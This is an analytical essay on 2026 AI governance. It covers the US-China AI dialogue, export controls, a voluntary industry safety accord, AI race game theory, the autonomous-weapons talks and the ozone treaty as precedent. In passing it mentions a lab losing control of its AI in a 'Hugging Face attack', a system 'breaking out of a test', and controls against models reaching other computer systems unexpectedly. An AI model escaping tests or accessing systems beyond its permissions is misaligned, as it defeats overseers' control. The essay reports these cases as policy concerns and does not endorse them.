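A limit on AI development would achieve little without the United States and China, which together have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither country accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

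### What the two governments agreed

US and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, so the same officials handle both tariffs and AI. This could help them trade a concession on AI for one on another issue, but trade disputes could also disrupt the AI talks.

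Trump and Xi formalized the dialogue at their Washington summit later that month. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
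| **Next meeting** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass humans. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese text. The two texts otherwise differ very little in wording, and neither contains a limit, a safety standard or a means of verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The channel belongs on the third rung of the ladder, with the Cold War hotline.

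The two governments set the second session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026). Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

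The understanding on military AI is vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said no major military operation should begin without human involvement, a much narrower rule. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

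The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, points out that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has answered that question or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

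This understanding may still have some value. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version extends the principle to other operations. But neither side gives up much by agreeing to it, since few generals want a machine to start a war on its own. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the danger is that commanders will come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. A rule that only requires a human to be involved would not prevent that.

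### The American case against limits

The American government has not agreed to limits mainly because it thinks losing the lead would be worse than the risks of keeping it. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

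Bessent also presents the lead as a safety measure. He says that Chinese models are already behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He is partly right, because a country whose rivals possess dangerous systems needs good defences, and restraint at home would not remove the systems abroad. But the argument depends on the greatest danger coming from other people's AI. It is much weaker if an American laboratory might lose control of its own, as happened for a time in the Hugging Face attack.

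After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he objects mainly to rules from an international body and would consider a deal with Xi. It is unknown which regulations he would consider moderate.

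Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the United States doesn't need a treaty to regulate many of the largest AI companies, because they are based there and it could regulate them through its own laws. A treaty would mainly add a constraint that Washington could not lift by itself. This reasoning leaves out the restraint that a treaty could secure from China in return.

### The Chinese case

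China says it supports global rules for AI. In September, according to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China values the UN's central role and wants a fair and reasonable system of governance. He also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, calling dialogue an "important pathway", as translated in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

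China's support for UN-centred rules does not extend to a slowdown. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for companies and governments to pace the development of frontier AI, the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called his warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wrote that China should be kept from becoming the dominant AI power. A country in second place also has reason to distrust a proposal that everyone slow down, since it might keep that country in second place.

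Chinese commentators were equally suspicious of the American offer to talk. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some thought the United States wanted the meeting because it feared China was gaining an advantage, having formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They also expected American controls to tighten whatever China did. If China's leaders share this view, they would expect agreeing to limits to mean a real concession without American restraint in return.

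Verification could ease this distrust, but it is also hard to agree on. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) or to its companies' training methods. Such access could expose commercial and military secrets. American companies have similar reasons for secrecy, so China is probably not the only obstacle.

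The UN also suits China diplomatically, because China's proposals offer developing countries the help with AI that they have asked for. General Assembly resolutions would not bind Chinese developers, so China can sincerely prefer the UN as a forum and still lose very little by supporting it.

### Export controls and the White House accord

The United States does try to limit AI development in China. It controls the sale of advanced chips, and the H200 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad.

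The extension could matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Enforcement will determine how much of this the new rules prevent. Bessent says China is buying few H200s while it develops its own chips, where he thinks it is "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

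Export controls appeal to a government that distrusts its rival because they work without the rival's consent, but they also make it harder to get the rival to agree to limits on AI development. China's commerce ministry said that the November rules violated understandings between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures. It then extended its own pause on restricting exports of gallium and other critical minerals, so for the moment it seems to want to protect the trade truce. Washington could in principle offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits, but it has not done so.

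At home, the Trump administration chose a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed at the end of September to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

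Officials and company representatives met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies agreed to the following:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a roadmap for technical controls that keep models from accessing other computer systems in unexpected ways.
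- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These dates make the accord more definite than most AI summit texts, and the controls address the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack. But the companies only have to publish a plan for those controls by the end of December. They will also hire their own auditors, and the accord does not limit how capable a model may become.

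China is not a party to the accord, and the accord does little to reassure Beijing because Chinese officials cannot see what auditors find at OpenAI. American officials also cannot see what happens inside Chinese laboratories.

### A two-state example

A simple game shows why both governments might refuse to limit AI even if each would prefer that both did. Two states each choose to limit their most advanced AI or to keep developing it. If both limit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one develops, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both develop, each gets 2. But if either develops, a disaster may occur with probability p and leave both with nothing, so the expected payoffs in those cases are the original payoffs multiplied by 1 − p.

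| Payoff to this state | Other state limits | Other state develops |
|---|---|---|
| **This state limits** | 3 | 1(1 − p) |
| **This state develops** | 5(1 − p) | 2(1 − p) |

If the other state develops AI, developing is always better, since 2(1 − p) is twice 1(1 − p). If the other state limits development, developing is better only when 5(1 − p) is more than 3, that is, when p is below 0.4.

Suppose p is 0.1. A state that develops gets 4.5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1.8 instead of 0.9 if it doesn't. So both states develop and get 1.8 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Without penalties, a promise to limit AI would not last, because each state gains by breaking it whatever the other does.

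Now suppose p is 0.6. A state that develops alone gets only 2, so it will hold back if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because a state that limits its AI while the other develops gets 0.4 instead of 0.8. Neither state wants to cheat on an agreement that the other keeps, but both may race because each fears the other will.

The trust they need depends on the danger. A state does better by limiting if it thinks the probability that the other will limit is more than

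(1 − p) ÷ (4p − 1)

| Probability of disaster (p) | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 9% |

A more severe warning helps in this game, whereas in the coalition model it could shrink the group of states that act. Development by either state is enough to risk the disaster here, so neither can rely on the other alone to hold back.

But the warning has to convince both states. Suppose the first believes that p is 0.6 and the second believes it is 0.1. The second will develop whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it expects 0.4 from limiting and 0.8 from developing, so it develops too, even though it is quite sure that both are making a terrible mistake. Even if both privately believe that p is 0.6, they will both develop if each thinks there is less than a 29 percent chance that the other shares its fear.

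The public statements of September 2026 made that kind of confidence hard to acquire. The Chinese side accused Amodei of fearmongering for America's benefit, while Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The two leaders may be more worried in private. Xi spoke at the summit of keeping AI under human control, and both sides softened their tone. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said how much AI matters to their rivalry, which makes drastic joint action very difficult.

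A promise to hold back would not solve the problem alone, because a state that secretly intends to develop also has reason to make that promise. Such a state gets 5(1 − p) if the other holds back and only 2(1 − p) if it doesn't. Talks about testing could still help, because evidence about the danger might raise a sceptical government's estimate of p. They would do less to build trust, which depends on seeing what the other side does.

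The result also depends on how much a state expects to gain by winning. If a lone developer gets 10 instead of 5, p has to exceed 0.7 before restraint becomes stable, and if it gets 30, p has to exceed 0.9. This makes it harder to persuade governments to stop by warning them about superintelligence, because a government that hears AI may become overwhelmingly powerful also learns how much it could gain by winning. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests that he has drawn that lesson.

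### When states can trade safety for speed

States in this example can only develop AI or limit it. In practice they also choose how carefully to develop it, and economists and political scientists have modeled races in which more careful development takes longer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, it considers a rival's safe win as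 good as its own.

If two teams know each other's capability, the leader can be only so careful before the other finds it worthwhile to cut safety and overtake. That limit is

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety and the risk falls to 60 percent.

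The formula supports part of the American argument, since a bigger lead allows more safety. Export controls might widen the lead, but they could also increase enmity, which reduces safety. The leader in the model automatically uses its lead to improve safety, whereas a real government has to choose to do so. Armstrong and his co-authors also find that adding more teams can make the race more dangerous, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would be easier to sustain if no third country were close behind.

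The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose that two fully hostile teams each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If neither team knows even its own capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the average risk rises to about 67 percent, because a team that learns it is just ahead has to give up nearly all its safety to stay there.

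If information reveals a lead of more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, the leader can be more careful than if it had not known. Information still raises the risk on average because close races are more common.

Later models drop some of these assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states rather than laboratories. The leader and the laggard can each move faster by sacrificing safety, and an accident harms both. This is closer to the position of the United States and China, where the trailing state's choices matter too. A leader that takes every precaution may still be harmed if the laggard takes risks, as players who were behind tended to do in the 2026 race experiment.

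In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager assume that the leader in a race is more likely, but not certain, to win. They call a race decisive if a small advantage greatly changes the chance of winning, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that states can be more careful when they learn that they are far apart, but become less careful when they learn that they are close. Disclosure can therefore increase or reduce safety, depending partly on what it reveals, which nobody knows in advance.

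All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. In the United States, private companies decide how carefully to build frontier AI, and they compete with one another as well as with China. A truce between the two governments would not end that competition unless both also restrained their own companies.

The models give the two governments a reason to be selective about what they share. Sharing evidence of how close the race is may make both less careful, but sharing evidence that a kind of system is dangerous gives both a reason to slow down. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices looks fairly safe by this standard, since a country can explain how it tests AI systems without revealing how good its own are. The incident channel is riskier, because a government that reports an AI system breaking out of a test also reveals that its laboratories have a system that can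 do this.

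## How do consensus rules weaken what is agreed?

The United States and China can each refuse a limit on their own AI. In a forum with a consensus rule, a text passes only if no state formally objects, so any member can block a limit for all members.

### The least willing state sets the ceiling

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this effect in a 1980 study of fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. His law of the least ambitious programme holds that if all the significant parties must agree, and they judge a measure only on its own merits, then "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, explain that the law also assumes that states weigh the consequences of each option and care only about their own gains.

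Suppose three states, A, B and C, bargain over a rule for a shared fish stock. The table shows what each would gain compared with having no agreement.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rule for all | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Strict rule for all | 14 | 9 | −8 | 15 |
| Strict rule, with C exempt | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

If the states choose between the first two rules, C blocks the strict one and they adopt the weak one, although the strict rule would give them almost twice the total benefit.

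A side payment can make a stricter rule acceptable to every state. If A pays C 6 and B pays C 4, the three end up with 8, 5 and 2 under the strict rule, each more than under the weak one. A package deal works similarly, by linking the rule to something else C wants. For example, A might open its ports to C's boats at a cost of 3, if that is worth 10 to C. Exempting C would also win everyone's consent, but C is the state that the strict rule would require to change the most.

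Governments can also pressure a reluctant member into agreeing. When EU members negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least willing. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave in. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled because too many governments were reluctant, and succeeded only after the EU switched to majority voting.

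These methods are harder to use for weapons, because a group of smaller states could probably offer little that would persuade Russia or the United States to give up a weapon that might decide a war.

Underdal later added that only states whose participation is indispensable have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, came into force without the United States. But a formal consensus rule gives a veto to every member, even one whose participation hardly matters.

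Hovi and Sprinz also point out that consensus rules protect the status quo, which is not always the least ambitious option. In 1996–97, Britain and others tried to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice but failed because the change required unanimity. Consensus rules may therefore make it hard to strengthen a weak first agreement or undo a strong one.

Governments often seem to prefer consensus even where they could vote. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, 47 percent of the formal decision rules call for unanimity or consensus, compared with 79 percent of the rules used in practice. The UN General Assembly does vote, and its Second Committee approved an AI text that way in November 2026 over 57 objections, but such resolutions are not binding.

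### How the talks on autonomous weapons began

Neither the UN's AI panel nor the Bridgetown summit covered military AI. States discuss one part of it, autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know which target the weapon will hit, or when.

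The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a formal group of governmental experts. Many states wanted this group to negotiate a treaty, but Russia, the United States and others opposed that in 2021, and the parties only extended the group's work (News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021)).

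In October 2023 António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to conclude a legal instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. A month later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the experts until 2026 to draft possible elements of one. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* objected that this left no time to negotiate the instrument itself before the deadline.

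Experts at the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva agreed on their text during the night of 4 September 2026. The Straits Times reports in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgment. According to RBC-Ukraine, the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Their objections weakened a text that was already non-binding and only listed ideas for a later agreement.

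In October a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained. Equal Times' *‘Killer robots’* reports that only Belarus, Russia and North Korea voted against an Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2024. The United States and Israel, which both have advanced military AI, had since joined the opposition.

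### What changed in the wording

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations and wanted to finish them within a year. The United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines (WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026)).

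Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes a compromise draft that the news agency AFP saw during the week. The table compares that draft with the outcome and with earlier mandates.

| Text | Task | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 mandate | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open |
| 2023 mandate | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Open |
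| Seven-country proposal, November 2026 | Negotiate a treaty within a year | Binding |
| Compromise draft, November 2026 | Launch negotiations towards a framework protocol | A protocol, mostly restating existing law |
| Final decision, 21 November 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years | Open; the experts will recommend one |

The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties replaced it. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the new word as "develop", while most other English reports give "elaborate".

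The loss of the word "protocol" probably mattered more. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But the Assembly had specified a convention, while the CCW's parties have specified only an "instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines.

The compromise draft would mostly have codified the humanitarian law that already applies to autonomous weapons, and left open whether states would add new rules. Even if the parties had adopted it, the protocol might have required little of them beyond their existing obligations.

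### Who objected, and why

Russia resisted most openly. It argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and it accused the European Union of politicising the talks, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. On the first day it blocked the agenda because it did not want the EU and campaign groups there as observers. Later it demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

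The United States also opposed a binding treaty, but diplomats told The Guardian that its delegation looked for a text everyone could accept. The American delegates pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week.

News reports disagree about where France and Germany stood. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the developers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement. WGCU counts France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding measures, which may explain why reporters placed it on both sides.

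China's position is also unclear. It abstained in October, but Antena 3 lists it among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or were open to one.

A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied in effect that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. He may well have been right, because under a consensus rule a government that dislikes a measure can stay silent if it expects another to block it. The number of objections is therefore a poor guide to the number of opponents, and removing Russia's veto might have exposed more resistance.

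### Progress or delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She stressed that a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The successive mandates offer some support for her view, since the experts have moved from discussing measures to drafting elements and will now write a whole instrument. The states with the most advanced weapons are also still taking part.

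The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states were content to talk for a 14th year while autonomous weapons "enable atrocities" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*).

The critics have the stronger case, because each improvement has taken two or three years and none has restricted a weapon. Russia or any other party can block the finished instrument in 2028. Meanwhile, more armies are acquiring autonomous systems, and a government that already has such weapons has more to lose from a ban than one that is only considering buying them.

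The talks could still be useful if they produce detailed rules that a later treaty can include. For that, the experts would have to keep the demanding passages in their drafts, and the September session gives little reason to expect that they will.

### What happens when states leave the forum

Supporters of a treaty may be able to get around a veto on starting negotiations without leaving the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of parties, at least 65, can convene a negotiating conference. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But some might not want to force a conference on Russia and the United States. The conference might also have to adopt its protocol by consensus, which would only postpone the veto.

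The other option is to negotiate elsewhere. States have done this for landmines, cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs) and nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | What members accept | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines (Ottawa Convention, 1997) | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer of anti-personnel mines; destroy stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten | US, Russia, China, India |
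| Cluster munitions (2008) | A similar ban; destroy stocks within eight years and clear land within ten | US, Russia, China, India |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | No development, testing, possession, use or threat of use | All nine nuclear-armed states |

States have negotiated limits on landmines both under a consensus rule and outside it, which allows a fairly direct comparison. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus to tighten their protocol on mines. The new version required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and generally required those that did not disable themselves to stay in marked and guarded areas. The United States, Russia, China and India all accepted it in the following years. Governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one outside the CCW in little more than a year, but none of those four countries joined it.

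The ban has achieved much more than the protocol among its members, which have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. It may also have influenced the United States, which, as WGCU notes, never ratified it but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks. Any such influence has limits, since the United States later sent anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions to Ukraine.

Countries may also leave a treaty if a major power has not joined it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never given up its mines. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty, whose members had made a real sacrifice by destroying their declared stocks.

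The nuclear treaty has the most ambitious text of the three but probably the least depth. States negotiated it at a UN conference that could decide by vote, and 122 of them voted to adopt it. None of its members had nuclear weapons when they joined, and nearly all had already promised not to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. No state has given up a warhead because of the ban, though it may strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons.

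In 2021, diplomats made much the same objection to an outside treaty on autonomous weapons, telling reporters that a ban would be of little use if only countries that did not produce the weapons signed it. Campaigners can reply that the landmine ban also put pressure on countries that did not sign it. But this pressure works best when people can see who has used the weapon, and public evidence does not always show whether a person approved a drone strike.

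An outside treaty can also affect later talks in the forum its members left. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them already committed to the full ban of 2008, refused because they thought the protocol would legitimise munitions made later. Here the consensus rule let the more ambitious states block a weaker measure. This protected the stronger standard, but it left the largest owners of cluster munitions not bound by even the weaker limit. A separate ban on autonomous weapons could likewise make its members less willing to accept a weaker rule that Russia and the United States might sign.

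## When have severe warnings been followed by strong commitments?

States have occasionally responded to a severe warning with strict, binding limits. The clearest case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which they have ended nearly all production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most ultraviolet radiation from the sun. The record on nuclear weapons is mixed. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on any control of the atomic bomb, but in 1963 they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

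### How the ozone treaty grew

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer two years earlier. Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Americans, who used nearly half of the world's CFCs, soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half.

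Governments took much longer to act together. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the negotiations, dates the first specific proposal for an international control on CFCs to 1983. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 gave states a general duty to protect the ozone layer but did not require any cuts. Two months later, British scientists led by Joseph Farman reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole.

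The table shows how the limits for richer countries changed. Halons are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. HCFCs and HFCs are substitutes for CFCs.

| Date and place | What scientists could show | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A theory based on known chemistry | Nothing |
| March 1985, Vienna | Models that predicted future ozone loss | A general duty, with no cuts |
| September 1987, Montreal | A hole over Antarctica, its cause still unproven | CFCs: freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998. Halons: freeze from 1992 |
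| 1990, London | Chlorine from CFCs causes the hole | CFCs and halons: zero by 2000 |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Ozone loss beyond the polar regions | CFCs: zero by 1996. Halons: zero by 1994 |
| 2007, Montreal | HCFCs harm both the ozone layer and the climate | An earlier end to HCFCs |
| 2016, Kigali | HFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate | Gradual cuts in HFCs |

When states signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would link the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs. The results came out two weeks later. The preamble, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), calls the controls "precautionary measures" and describes harm only as "likely". The hole probably made the talks more urgent, but it was not yet proof that CFCs were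 to blame.

The first cuts were also far from a solution. Scientific evidence at the time suggested that halving CFCs would keep ozone loss small, but states abandoned that target within three years. Under the London text, they were already due to meet again in 1992 to speed up the cuts. By the time Sunstein wrote, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent.

### Why the United States wanted deep cuts

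The United States entered the 1987 negotiations proposing a 95 percent cut. The European Community suggested a freeze and preferred to "wait and learn", partly because Britain was concerned about its chemical company ICI. The 50 percent cut was a compromise between the two positions.

The Reagan administration was itself divided. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted strong controls, while the White House budget office doubted they were worth the cost. Sunstein reports that a study by the president's economic advisers settled the dispute by finding that controls would cost much less, and help much more, than expected. The EPA's own figures, in 1985 dollars, pointed the same way:

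| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| US makes the cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Other countries join the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million deaths from it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if the world cut CFCs by half. A forecast over almost two centuries is very uncertain, and the dollar value of the benefit depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to people not yet born. But even a fiftieth of the benefit the EPA estimated for unilateral action would have exceeded the cost.

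In the coalition model, the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. Birdal argues in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection* that this interest, together with America's power to punish countries that did not cooperate, explains the treaty's success. The treaty was still very valuable to the United States because action by other countries would more than double its benefit.

American companies dropped their opposition to CFC controls in 1986, apparently because they had made good progress on safe substitutes. They had more to gain from a ban than most polluters do. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that the firms making CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. The warning may also have helped bring about the substitutes, since a company has little reason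 to replace a profitable chemical unless it expects customers or governments to turn against it.

### How the treaty kept its members and tightened its limits

The protocol gave states several reasons to join and stay, including the threat of trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and the treaty provided for a later ban on products containing them. A non-member could avoid these bans only by showing that it obeyed the same limits. According to Barrett, members never had to carry out the threat. He thinks other countries believed it because restricting trade was in members' own interest, since a member that cut its production would otherwise lose business to factories abroad.

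Poorer countries received more time and, later, money. The 1987 Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay their cuts by ten years, but it promised aid only vaguely. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover these countries' costs, starting at $240 million. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests that the fund mattered to them, but the fund cannot explain why other states signed in 1987, before it existed.

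The protocol was also unusually easy to tighten. Expert panels had to review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. After each review, the parties could deepen the cuts for any listed chemical. If they tried and failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting could decide, provided that majority accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, usually after six months. Adding a new chemical was slower, because states had to ratify an amendment.

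Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the 50 percent cut in CFCs would take effect automatically unless a two-thirds majority, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A reluctant state therefore needed a large coalition to weaken the treaty, whereas under a consensus rule it could have blocked the cut alone.

According to *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), the panels' advice went to governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience", so delegates did not negotiate its wording as they do with IPCC summaries. The experts could also tell governments which uses of CFCs already had a workable replacement, and governments can act on that information more easily than on a warning.

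Rules for later changes cannot by themselves explain the protocol's success. Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, finds that more than half of the environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 include rules for amendments or similar changes, and few of those agreements have achieved as much.

### Which cause mattered most

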